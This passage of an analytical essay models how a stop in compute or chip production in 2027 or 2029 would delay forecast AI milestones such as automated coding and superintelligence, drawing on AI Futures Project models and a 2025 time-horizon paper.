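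The other part is that software progress fades slowly. In the model, tenfold more computing power for experiments gives about 2.5 times as much research effort. At recent and projected rates, growth in computing power multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 a year, while growth in the number of human researchers and engineers multiplies it by only 1.1 to 1.2. Computing power therefore accounts for roughly 70 percent of the growth in research effort. When computing power stops growing, researchers can still work as fast as before. But each further improvement takes more effort to find, and research effort is now growing much more slowly, so progress gradually slows.

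A rough calculation comes close to the model's figures of 2.2 years for the 2029 case and 12 years for the 2027 case. The estimate implies that larger training runs normally supply about half of all progress and better software the other half. A stop immediately removes the half that comes from larger training runs. In the 2029 case, only 1.2 years' worth of progress remains and software is still improving at close to its old pace, so the remaining progress takes about twice as long, or 2.4 years. In the 2027 case, a little over three years' worth remains. Over such a long stretch, software improves at only about half its old pace on average, so total progress runs at a quarter of normal speed and takes about 13 years.

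### What the model omits about recovery

Growth never resumes in these runs, so the nine-year delay applies to a permanent stop. The model doesn't represent fabs, yields or suppliers. It also doesn't automate hardware research, so it can't show AI helping engineers rebuild the chip industry after a freeze.

A halt in chipmaking would also affect AI companies less directly than the run assumes. The leading companies don't use most of the world's AI computing power, as Epoch AI points out, so they could keep growing for a while by buying or renting chips from others. But some chips would fail each year, and nobody could replace them.

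If a freeze ends, the lag in the scenarios roughly limits how late a milestone can arrive. Suppose computing power returns to its old growth path 4.5 years late, as in the middle version of the warm idle. At any level of computing power, researchers would then have had 4.5 more years to improve their software than without the freeze. A milestone should therefore arrive at most about 4.5 years late, which would put the Automated Coder no later than 2034 or 2035 instead of 2039. This limit does not hold if researchers leave the field during the freeze, or if the lag keeps growing after it.

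A different model suggests that the delay could be close to that ceiling. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) looks at the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. It assumes that this time horizon grows in fixed proportion to computing power:

$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}.$$

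The paper estimates the ratio from OpenAI's record and combines it with the company's projected spending on computing up to 2030. It applies the formula to a gradual slowdown rather than a stop. Taken literally, the formula implies that AI would make no progress while computing power stood still, and that every later milestone would slip by the full lag. That is probably too strong, because researchers can improve software on the chips they have. Timing matters in both models. In the paper's forecasts, longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more, because AI has further to go to reach them and spends more time in the period of slow growth on the way.

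The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again and added two ways of estimating the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The group also began to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly, partly to test policies that reduce computing power. It didn't publish a new run of the 2027 and 2029 stops, and the model still leaves out automated hardware research.

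A stop in 2027 would have much less effect if the Automated Coder were due earlier. If it would otherwise arrive in mid-2028, only a year and a half of progress would remain at the start of 2027. By the same rough calculation as for the 2029 stop, that progress would take about three years without further growth in computing power, so the delay would be a year and a half instead of nine years. With these earlier dates, a freeze that began in 2029 would more likely than not come too late to delay automated coding at all. It could still lengthen the time from automated coding to superintelligence, which grew from 1.3 years to four in the spring run.
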